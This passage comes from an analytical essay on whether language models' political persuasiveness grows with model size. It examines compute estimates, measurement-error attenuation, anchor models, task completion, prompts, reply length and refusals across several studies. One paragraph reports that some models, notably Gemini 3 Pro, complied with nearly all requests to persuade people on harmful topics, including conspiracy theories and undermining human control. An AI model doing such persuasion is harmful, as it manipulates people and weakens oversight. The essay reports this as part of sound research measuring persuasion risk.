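The Grok-3 estimate is the best of these because it is based on hardware, training time and statements by xAI. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fitted a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched GPT-4o's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For example, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

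This method also makes estimated size partly a measure of general ability. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves derived from the scores. Persuasiveness isn't one of the benchmarks, but a similar problem arises if more capable models also tend to be more persuasive. Good post-training raises a model's benchmark scores and therefore its estimated compute. The fitted line then attributes some of the resulting gain in persuasiveness to size.

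Hackenburg and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's compute by multiplying Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten. They cited a post by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and an article in the newsletter Interconnects for the claim that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. But Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, meaning the true figure could be up to 31 times higher or lower.

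Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the study's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's own hardware estimates favour the higher figure. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that maximum. Combining the low ends of these ranges gives about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and combining the high ends gives about 7 × 10²⁶. The study's figure is within this range, while the list's is below it.

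The choice matters most when a comparison includes only a few models. With the study's compute figures, an unweighted line through the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 rises by about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4.5's compute is changed to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same persuasion results give a line that falls by about 0.2 points per tenfold increase.

The study's table of models also has two inconsistent entries for Qwen1.5-110B, its token count and its compute. The table lists 110 billion parameters and 4.0 trillion tokens, which makes 2.64 × 10²⁴ operations, but it gives 1.98 × 10²⁴, which matches 3.0 trillion tokens. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the accepted manuscript of the *Science* article. It hardly matters for the slope, since a factor of 1.33 in compute corresponds to 0.2 points on the pooled line.

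The entry for GPT-3.5-turbo is harder to explain. It lists about 20 billion parameters and 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Together, these would require about 21 trillion training tokens, more than the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The two figures may describe different versions of GPT-3.5. If the parameter count is right, the model probably belongs further to the left.

### What wrong sizes do to the slope

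Random errors in the vertical variable make a slope less precise but leave it right on average. Random errors in the horizontal variable make it too flat, because they spread the points out sideways without changing their height. Statisticians call this attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to the true sizes and to persuasiveness, then on average

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true log sizes and E is the variance of the errors in log size.

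If the typical error is a factor of two, its standard deviation is log₁₀ 2 = 0.30, so E is 0.09. If it is a factor of three, the standard deviation is 0.48 and E is 0.23. The next table applies the formula to three sets of models from the conversation study, using the spread of their recorded sizes as V and assuming that every size is uncertain.

| Models | V | Share of the slope left if sizes are typically wrong by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 3 |
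|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.8 | 95% | 89% |
| Seven developer post-trained models | 1.05 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 0.31 | 77% | 58% |

A true slope of 1.59 across all 17 models would therefore appear as about 1.5 or 1.4. The actual reduction is smaller, because the sizes of the 12 open models are public. An error of a factor of two or three is minor over a range of four orders of magnitude, but it matters when comparing three large closed models whose recorded sizes differ by only a factor of 12.

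The attenuation formula assumes that the recorded size scatters around the true size. If the recorded size is instead a best guess, with the true size equally likely to be above or below it on the logarithmic scale, there is no attenuation and the slope is right on average. Estimates for closed models probably contain both kinds of error.

Errors in recorded size needn't be random, either. If every recorded size were three times too large, the fitted line would move to the right but keep its slope. A systematic error changes the slope only if it varies with size, and here it probably does, since the uncertain sizes are mostly at the right end. Points far from the average size have the most leverage, so moving them changes the slope most. The smallest Qwen model has about as much leverage as Grok-3, but its size is known.

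Suppose the 17 models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.59. If the recorded compute of both GPT-4o versions, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 is three times too large, an unweighted fit gives a slope of about 1.41. If it is three times too small, the fit gives about 1.77. Underestimating the largest models' compute therefore makes the slope steeper, the opposite of attenuation. Overestimating it flattens the slope and also makes the curve appear to level off at the top, even if the true relation is a straight line.

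These changes are smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the pooled slope, whose interval runs from 1.07 to 2.13. Errors in model size are therefore unlikely to explain why larger models are more persuasive across the full range of sizes, but they could easily produce or hide a slope among the leading closed models.

### Can the curve reach the models of 2026?

Extending the curve to current closed models would require knowing their sizes, but almost no public estimates exist. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations contains none released in 2026. For some models released in 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, Epoch AI gives no compute figure and judges only that they passed the threshold.

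The method used for GPT-4o doesn't work well for newer models. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on computation used while answering. It also declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Training methods had improved since the release of the models Epoch AI had estimated this way, so the method would have overestimated the compute Google used.

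OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer. Estimating the training compute also requires the type of chip and the length of training. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their maximum, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or 10²⁶ in one month and 6 × 10²⁶ in six. Newer chips could more than double those totals. The plausible range therefore spans more than a factor of ten, which corresponds to a difference of over 1.6 points on the pooled line.

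Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Capability scores and release dates are available for closed models whose compute is secret, but plotting persuasiveness against either one does not measure how it scales with size.

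## What does a trend by release date or general capability show?

A graph of persuasiveness by release date requires no estimates of model size, and it suits the practical question of how persuasive the models on sale next year will be.

The drawback is that many things change in a year. Developers train with more compute and better text, find algorithms that get more out of each operation, revise their post-training, and make product decisions such as how long a reply should be. Newer models have also read more recent news, which probably helps them argue about current policies. If b is the slope for training compute and g is the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, then

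trend per year = b × g + the contribution of everything else that changes with time.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 tenfold increases, and b is the pooled conversation slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase. Compute then adds 1.1 points a year. If measured effects rise by 3 points a year, the other 1.9 must come from other factors. Nobody can work out this split from the date trend alone. The trend may still be a decent forecast, as long as compute and the other factors keep growing together.

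Newer models aren't always larger. GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, took less training compute. Using release date as a proxy for size would therefore attribute GPT-5's improvements to an increase in size that probably didn't happen.

For example, in the third experiment of the 2025 conversation study, an unweighted line through the persuasion estimates for Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and both versions of GPT-4o rises by 3 to 4 points per year of release date. A line through the same four estimates against the study's compute figures falls by about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. Four models released within eight months can't establish either trend, but persuasiveness can evidently rise with release date in a sample where it doesn't rise with compute.

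In an early study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), Anthropic reported that each generation of its Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before. Anthropic had not disclosed the models' sizes, so the result does not tie this progress to scale.

### Seven models in two waves

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran a larger comparison of newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. In November they kept Grok 4 and replaced the others with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.

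The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Afterwards participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The control group watched an unrelated video or, in some cases, saw a blank page. The published headline figures give the change in the share of people on the chatbot's side. Counting each step of the five-point scale as 25 points instead gives effects on a 0–100 scale, like those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

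The ranking by company was fairly stable across the two generations, with Claude models generally first, Google's and OpenAI's models in the middle and Grok 4 last. Grok's position is the firmer finding, because on the full scale it came last on both issues in August and in all four combinations of issue and side in November. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in two of those four and GPT-5 in the other two. Their averages were almost equal, at 14.4 and 14.1 points, and which one led depended on the prompt.

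Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability drive a substantial increase in persuasiveness, which is a stronger claim than their design can support. They didn't vary capability while holding other things constant, and they didn't include a capability score in their analysis. Only three companies replaced a model between the waves, and each new model could differ from its predecessor in size, training text and post-training at once.

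Grok 4 also fits the claim poorly. The paper cites it as an example of the leap in capability because xAI reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, about double the score of OpenAI's o3. In August it was also the newest of the four models. If capability or release date mainly determined the ranking, Grok 4 should have done well, but it came last. A practice that companies keep from one generation to the next, such as their style of post-training, would explain the ranking more easily.

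The better argument for an increase comes from comparing chatbots with campaign advertisements. An earlier experiment, run by some of the same researchers using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between a chatbot and a campaign video. In August 2025, the four chatbots taken together raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5.

For the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used the video's effect from the earlier experiment, which was 9.7 percentage points. The new participants differed somewhat from the earlier ones in party, ideology, age and other characteristics. When the researchers reweighted the earlier results to match the new sample, the estimate for the same video dropped to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points exceeds both estimates, but 3.8 points is a large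 change to get from the make-up of the audience. Comparisons of old and new models in different samples have the same problem.

### Grok 4 as an anchor

An anchor model is an unchanged model that researchers test in several studies to put their results on a common scale. Grok 4 can serve as one here. If its measured effect changes between waves, the cause should be the experiment or chance, since the model is supposedly the same.

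Averaged over all the tasks in each wave, Grok 4 shifted opinion by 12.2 points in August and 10.3 in November. In August the chatbots argued for in-state tuition and against the minimum wage increase, whatever the participant already thought. In November they always argued against the participant's own view, which added two tasks. Grok 4 shifted opinion by only 4.3 points when arguing against in-state tuition and 7.9 when arguing for the minimum wage increase. On the two tasks included in both waves, its average effect rose from 12.2 to 14.1 points, though chance could explain that rise.

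The change of tasks pulled down the other companies' averages too. Claude's went from 15.2 points in August to 14.4 in November, which makes Sonnet 4.5 look no better than Sonnet 4. It is more informative to take each model's lead over Grok 4 on the same task in the same wave:

lead = model's effect − Grok 4's effect

standard error of the lead ≈ √(SE² of the model + SE² of Grok 4).

The table gives these leads in points on the 0–100 scale, with 95% margins calculated from the published standard errors.

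| Company and models | Tuition, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 3.1 ± 2.3 | 9.8 ± 4.2 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 3.2 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 1.2 ± 2.2 | 4.7 ± 4.2 | 1.5 ± 2.1 | 1.5 ± 3.2 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 1.4 ± 2.2 | 2.0 ± 4.2 | 1.5 ± 2.1 | 3.3 ± 3.2 |

The margins are probably a little too wide, because all the models in a wave share a control group, and chance errors in that group cancel when one effect is subtracted from another. Comparing models within tasks also makes the estimates much more precise. The published November averages have large standard errors because they include the variation between tasks. Subtracting Grok 4's average from Claude's gives Claude a lead of 4.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 14, which is too wide to be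 much use.

Averaged over the two shared tasks, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew by 3.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.8), from 3.0 (1.5 to 4.6) to 6.7 (4.1 to 9.4). Google's lead grew by 1.7 points and OpenAI's by 1.2, but both intervals include zero. The comparison with Grok 4 therefore gives some support to the idea that the newer models were more persuasive, which the unadjusted averages had obscured.

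Nearly all of the growth in Claude's lead, though, comes from the tuition task, where the audience changed most. In August, the average opinion before the conversation was 2.8 on the five-point scale, near the middle, so many participants already agreed with the chatbot and had little room to move. In November, everyone who heard the case for in-state tuition had started out opposed. The minimum wage task is the fairer comparison because its August average was 4.2, meaning most participants already disagreed with the chatbot, as all of them did in November. On that task, Claude's lead grew by 0.7 points and Google's did not grow, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each change.

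Magnifying every model's effect equally would not explain why Claude's lead grew from 3.1 to 9.8 points with the new tuition audience. Grok 4's effect on that task rose by only about a tenth, and the same proportional increase for every model would have raised Claude's lead to only about 3.4 points. Sonnet 4.5 may well have been better at making this particular case, or people opposed to in-state tuition may respond unusually well to Claude, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

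Anchoring subtracts the anchor model's effect, which assumes that a change of audience or task adds the same number of points to every model's effect. This assumption is clearly doubtful. In November, Claude led Grok 4 by 9.8 points when both argued for in-state tuition and by 1.0 when both argued against it. With several anchors, researchers could at least check whether the anchors' effects all changed by the same amount.

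The anchor also has to be the same version of the model, and a shared name doesn't guarantee that, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed. Chen and colleagues report that Grok 4 wrote a median of 648 words per conversation in August and 579 in November. The new tasks and participants could explain the drop, but so could an update to the model.

A change in lead is also hard to estimate precisely because it combines four estimated effects. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the change has a standard error of 2 points, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points to either side. Testing Sonnet 4 again in November, alongside Sonnet 4.5, would have allowed a comparison that needed only two estimates and no assumption about the anchor.

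### Why 9.4 and 13.9 points are not a trend

Comparing separate studies is even harder. *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, a news article on the 2025 conversation study, gives an average effect of 9.4 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, report 13.9 points for the models they tested against human persuaders, including champion debaters. The 4.5-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI became that much more persuasive in about a year.

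But most of the design changed between the two studies. In the 2026 study, every model that tried to change opinions had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. The earlier study divided its conversations among several strategies, and its information prompt was 2.26 points more effective than a plain instruction to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already reached 11.76 points across all prompts. That is 2.14 points below 13.9, a gap about the size of the prompt effect.

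The 2026 study also used ten political positions instead of 707, and the debaters had chosen them by vote as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. Issues on which a debater can easily move people are probably easier for a model too. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in 2025. The control group changed from people who had no persuasive conversation to people who chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic, and it isn't obvious which way that moves the estimate. The 2026 average also covers only leading commercial models, while the 2025 average includes small open models.

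Both studies tested GPT-4o, so if they used the same version, the change in its measured persuasiveness would estimate the combined effect of differences in prompts, issues and participants. Only newer models' gains beyond that change would count as progress.

In the 2026 study, the order of the models again fits their developers better than their release dates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by a group that includes GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as the consistently best performer. Opus 4.1 is older than GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so a trend by release date would have placed it below both. The order is only approximate, since the study's several experiments did not all use the same models.

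### General capability as the axis

A general capability score, such as Epoch AI's index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The score reflects better algorithms and post-training as well as size, so a small model with excellent training can score the same as a much larger one. Plotting persuasiveness against this score is a reasonable way to check whether models that do well on ordinary tests also tend to be persuasive, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect of size.

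A correlation with capability can also mislead, because compute, training text and post-training affect both benchmark scores and persuasiveness. The two can rise together even if the skills that benchmarks measure contribute nothing to persuasion. They can also correlate simply because both rise over time. If scores rise by 10 points a year and persuasive effects by 2, for unrelated reasons, models from five successive years will show a nearly perfect correlation. Comparing models released at about the same time removes this shared trend, and Grok 4 came last in such a comparison in August 2025.

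Capability may contribute directly, since a model needs to know the subject and follow an objection to answer it well. If so, capability mediates the effect of size. But persuasiveness can change a great deal while capability stays the same. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited their models' messages to roughly the length and speed of human debaters' messages. The average reply shrank from 294 words to 55, and the models had to wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. The persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

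The models' benchmark scores had not changed. A company that gives its next chatbot longer default replies could therefore make it more persuasive, and on a graph of persuasiveness against capability, the gain would look like a result of greater intelligence. Something like this may have happened between the two waves of Chen and colleagues' study. Claude's median output per conversation rose from 644 words, about as much as Grok 4's, to 769, a third more than Grok 4's. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 wrote 1,096 words and was still much less persuasive than Claude on the tuition task.

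Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 would help separate the effect of capability from that of training compute, if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5, the newer and generally more capable model, took less compute to train. The 2025 conversation study tested GPT-4.5, and Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, but neither tested both. If GPT-5 were more persuasive in the same experiment, with the same prompts and participants, extra training compute could not be the reason.

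## Does the curve measure persuasive skill or the ability to do the task?

A message can fail to persuade because its argument is weak or because it contains no argument. Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the single-message study, wrote some messages that were incoherent or off topic. Both kinds of failure lower a model's point on the scaling curve, so the curve alone can't distinguish them.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate persuasive skill from the ability to do the task by using a task-completion score. A message earns one point for being legible (mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar), one for being about the assigned issue, and one for arguing for the assigned side. A model's score, from 0 to 3, is the average over its 30 messages. A dull, obvious argument still scores 3 if it is readable and on the right side.

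Two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages and agreed on 581 of 600 judgements, or 96.8%. A third settled the disagreements. GPT-4 matched these final ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score all 730 messages, including ten by human writers. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, when judging which side a message took. These percentages slightly overstate how reliable the ratings are when most messages pass, because raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of messages at random will agree 82% of the time.

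The researchers also measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. Only task completion significantly predicted persuasiveness. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had an estimated persuasive effect of about zero, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus at a perfect 3. When the researchers added the score to their meta-regression, the coefficient for size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while the score remained significant. They had not pre-registered this analysis.

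### How failed messages can create a slope

Suppose that messages that fail the task change nobody's mind. A model's persuasive effect is then

effect = share of messages that do the task × effect of a message that does it.

In the following invented example, every model argues equally well, and a message that does the task always shifts opinion by 8 points.

| Parameters | Share of messages that do the task | Persuasive effect |
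|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 20% | 1.6 |
| 1 billion | 60% | 4.8 |
| 10 billion | 95% | 7.6 |
| 100 billion | 100% | 8.0 |

A line fitted to these values rises by 2.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, not far below the single-message study's 2.9, even though all the models argue equally well. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds only 0.4 points, and increasing the size further would add nothing. If some of the failed messages argued for the wrong side, they would push opinion the wrong way and make the slope even steeper.

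In the real data too, an unweighted line depends heavily on the results of the smallest models, because the four with half a billion parameters or fewer account for about 45% of the variation in log size among the 24 models.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that their result held without Pythia-70M, an outlier whose messages readers were much more likely to attribute to an AI, so the slope doesn't depend on that one model. But three other models with half a billion parameters or fewer remained in the sample. A stricter check would remove every model with a task-completion score below, say, 2.9 and refit the line. If the slope came mostly from failed messages, it would fall towards zero. If it stayed near 2.9 points, larger models would have to be better at arguing as well. Removing models also makes the estimate less precise, so a loss of statistical significance alone wouldn't show which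 explanation is right.

One comparison suggests that the slope would fall. On the published line, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, yet neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. With the number of readers involved, the standard error of this comparison is about 1.5 points, so a true gap of 4.7 would usually have been significant. However, the researchers chose Qwen1.5-7B as their example from five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and when estimates are noisy, a model that stands out often does so partly by chance.

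### Adjusting for a mediator

If task completion is a mediator of the effect of size, then

slope without adjustment = u + v × w.

In a hypothetical example, a tenfold increase in model size adds 0.9 points of persuasion among models with the same completion score. It also raises the completion score by 0.5, and each unit of that score adds 4 points of persuasion. The slope is then 2.9 points per tenfold increase (0.9 + 0.5 × 4) without adjustment for the completion score, and 0.9 with it.

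Both slopes can be correct because they measure different things. The slope of 2.9 measures how much more persuasive larger models are, for whatever reason, and the slope of 0.9 measures how much size still adds once models can do the task. The second is more useful for a forecast because the leading models can already do the task.

The adjusted slope is only right, though, if nothing unmeasured affects both completion and persuasion. The quality of a model's training text may well affect both. Take an extreme case in which completion has no effect on persuasion at all, and both depend on size (counted in tenfold steps) and on training quality:

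completion = size + quality

persuasive effect = 2 × size + 2 × quality.

If quality is unrelated to size, a regression on size alone gives the correct slope of 2. But quality equals completion minus size, so a regression on both size and completion gives

persuasive effect = 0 × size + 2 × completion.

If we compare models with equal completion scores, size appears to have no effect on persuasiveness and completion appears to explain all of it, when the reverse is true. A small model can match a large one's completion score only if it was trained better, which also makes it more persuasive. The comparison is therefore between well-trained small models and badly trained large ones.

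The single-message study also found a size coefficient near zero and a significant completion score. The real case is surely less extreme, because an incoherent message can hardly persuade anyone. But the regression can't show how much of the drop in the size coefficient is due to mediation and how much is due to bias.

The size coefficient may still be above zero even if it loses significance once the regression controls for task completion. Size and completion rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If their correlation across models is 0.8, the standard error of the size coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.7, other things being equal. The original slope of 1.26 points per natural-log unit had a standard error of about 0.31, which would become 0.52. With that standard error, a slope that had fallen only to 1.0 would narrowly miss significance.

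Hackenburg and colleagues write in the PNAS article that their design "does not license strong inferences of mediation". Bocconi University, where one of the authors works, made a stronger claim in its summary of the study, writing that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared" after the adjustment.

An experiment could avoid the problem by having each model rewrite its messages until they met all three criteria, and showing participants only the messages that did. Any remaining slope would come from differences between messages that do the task. Anyone could do something similar with the existing data by refitting the curve using only the messages that score 3, because the researchers published all 720 messages and assigned them to readers at random.

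Mediators can also hide an effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compares language models with people who were paid to persuade. One of the models, from DeepSeek, had no significant overall advantage over the people. Five features of its wording accounted for a gain of 3.24 points, about half of it from maximizers (words such as "completely"), but everything else about its messages accounted for a loss of 4.58. A flat scaling curve could hide opposing effects in the same way, for example if larger models argued better but also hedged more.

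### Which prompt should the curve use?

Leading models can all follow a simple prompt, but the same prompt doesn't suit them equally well. Chen and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot either a plain instruction to persuade or the 2025 conversation study's information prompt, which asks for facts and evidence. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side in their second wave.

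| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Average | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.7 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, so the effect of the prompt depends on the model (an interaction effect). A study that used only one of these prompts would have ranked GPT-5 either above Claude or below Grok.

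The individual figures have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so Claude's gain of 2.9 points from the information prompt could easily be chance. GPT-5's loss is more credible because GPT-4.1 also did worse with that prompt in the first wave, where its effect dropped from 17.1 points with the plain prompt to 12.7 (the standard error of the difference is about 1.6). Oddly, the information prompt had worked especially well in the conversation study for two slightly older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

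Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 did well with the plain prompt because it often urged people to act, for instance by calling their state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. They acknowledge that the chatbot's choice of strategy may also depend on how receptive the person is. Asking someone to make a phone call makes more sense if they already agree.

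As with post-training, how well a prompt suits a model biases the slope only if it varies with size, but it easily could. A prompt that asks for facts probably favours models that know more facts, which would steepen the curve. A prompt that prescribes a bad strategy could flatten it if larger models follow instructions more faithfully. In the conversation study, the prompts for moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. A model that followed them faithfully may have been less persuasive than one that followed them only loosely.

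Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged results over prompts. The single-message study used three similar wordings, and the conversation study used eight different strategies. An average is a reasonable guide to what a typical user would get, but it depends on which prompts the researchers include. Each model's effect with its best prompt is a better guide to what a determined propagandist could achieve. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are level when each uses its best prompt, but Claude is 3 points ahead when results are averaged over prompts.

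Choosing the best prompt biases the estimated effect upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually high partly by chance. If the prompts are equally good and their errors independent, the best of two overstates the true effect by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of three by 0.85 and the best of eight by 1.42.

This bias can also distort the slope, since it is larger for models with fewer participants. In the single-message study, each of a small model's three prompts had about 115 readers, while each prompt for one of the four largest models had about 800. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, using the best prompt's result would overstate the small model's effect by about 2 points and the large model's by about 0.7, which would flatten the curve. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing each model's prompt with half of the participants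 and measuring its effect with the other half.

### Reply length and the number of claims

The single-message study asked every model for about 200 words, so large models had little opportunity to be more persuasive by writing more. They do have that opportunity in conversations. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

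The 0.30 figure comes from comparing the eight prompts, which the researchers assigned at random, so it doesn't just reflect receptive people drawing more claims out of a model. But a prompt that asks for facts also changes the tone and structure of the replies, and this method attributes any effect of those changes to the claims.

The 2026 experiment that limited models to human length and speed, which cut their effect by 4.2 points, is more direct because the researchers restricted the replies themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of that experiment, reports that conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the limits and 6.5 without them, so people weren't simply leaving earlier. Participants' ratings of the model's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale,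 while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood each fell by between 6 and 7. In a regression that included both words and claims, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

However, the effect per claim seems to be smaller than in 2025. The limits removed about 25 claims per conversation, so at 0.30 points per claim the expected loss was 7.5 points. The actual loss was only 4.2 points, even though the limits also made the replies shorter and slower. Additional claims probably matter less when a conversation already contains many.

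Chen and colleagues' results fit the claims explanation less well. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, and found almost no relation between opinion change and the use of sources, evidence and numbers. These ratings are cruder than a count of claims, but the study's information prompt also led the models to use more evidence without making them more persuasive overall.

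If larger models make more claims because they know more, the number of claims mediates the effect of model size on persuasiveness, but if it's because developers give their largest models longer default replies, length confounds that effect. Testing small and large models with and without a length limit would show how much of the scaling curve's slope depends on length. The 2026 experiment can't show this because it included only leading models.

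Even those models followed length instructions so loosely that the researchers had to reset each model's word target daily to get the right average. Small models would probably do worse, and the comparison would again depend partly on how well each model follows instructions.

### Refusals

A model may also fail the task by refusing it. If a model shifts opinion by 10 points when it argues and by nothing when it refuses, a refusal rate of 20% reduces its measured effect to 8 points. That 2-point loss is larger than the estimated gain from ten times the training compute, based on the pooled conversation slope.

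Refusals have hardly affected the existing comparisons. Chen and colleagues' chatbots agreed to persuade in every conversation across both waves except one in the second, when Claude discussed both sides instead. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also complied fully in the single-message study. But these studies covered ordinary policy questions such as the minimum wage.

Models differ much more in whether they comply with requests on harmful topics. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) counted how often models tried to persuade when asked, but did not measure whether they succeeded. On clearly harmful topics such as terrorism, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts. They also refused 15 to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control,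 which earlier models had almost never refused.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with nearly every request on the harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attempt rate also varied with how much it reasoned before answering, from about 90% on the low setting to 25% on the high one. The same model, with the same training compute, could therefore appear at very different heights on a persuasion curve for such topics.

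If the newest and largest models refuse most often, a curve for conspiracy theories could level off or fall even as their persuasive skill increases. Excluding refused conversations would create a different bias, because a model that declined the hardest topics would be scored only on the easier ones. It is better to report refusal rates separately and compare persuasive skill on topics that no model refuses.

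## How noisy is the measured effect of a single model?

If Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the single-message study, every model's measured effect would change. Different people would read the messages, the control group would be new, the models would write different messages, and the researchers might choose different issues. These sources of error are roughly independent, so their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

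variance of a model's measured effect ≈ s²/n₁ + s²/n₀ + τ²(messages)/m + τ²(issues)/k.

The first two terms sum to the square of the usual standard error, which depends on the spread of opinions (s) and the numbers of readers (n₁) and control participants (n₀). In the third term, τ(messages) is the standard deviation of true persuasiveness among messages, and m is the number of messages the model wrote. The fourth term is the equivalent for variation among issues, where k is the number of issues. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first two terms.

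### Readers per model

Hackenburg and colleagues split the roughly 19,500 people who read a model's message equally among four model size classes, about 4,900 per class. The 14 smallest models shared one class, so each had only about 350 readers, compared with about 810 for each of the six models from 9 to 40 billion parameters and 2,400 for each of the four largest.

The spread of opinions was about 30 points. This estimate comes from the AIC and BIC, two scores of fit that the researchers report for their curves. The gap between the scores depends on the number of readers, and the AIC then gives the spread of opinions around the curve. The estimate is slightly too high for this purpose because it includes differences in how popular the ten policies are and ignores the adjustments for party, ideology and political knowledge.

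With a standard deviation of 30 points and about 5,200 people in the control group, the standard error of the measured effect is 1.7 points for each of the smallest models, 1.1 for each of the medium ones and 0.7 for each of the four largest. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the standard error would be 1.4 for the smallest models and 0.6 for the largest.

Most of the differences being measured are between one and three points. On the published line, for example, a model with 6.9 billion parameters should beat one with 1 billion by 2.4 points. But the 95% margin on the difference between two models of that class is about ±4.5 points, so the study was unlikely to distinguish Pythia-1B from Pythia-6.9B. It compares whole size classes much better, because a class average, with 4,900 readers, has a standard error of about 0.4 points, not counting the control group. A fitted line can therefore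 be informative even when most of its points are too noisy to rank individually.

### Thirty messages per model

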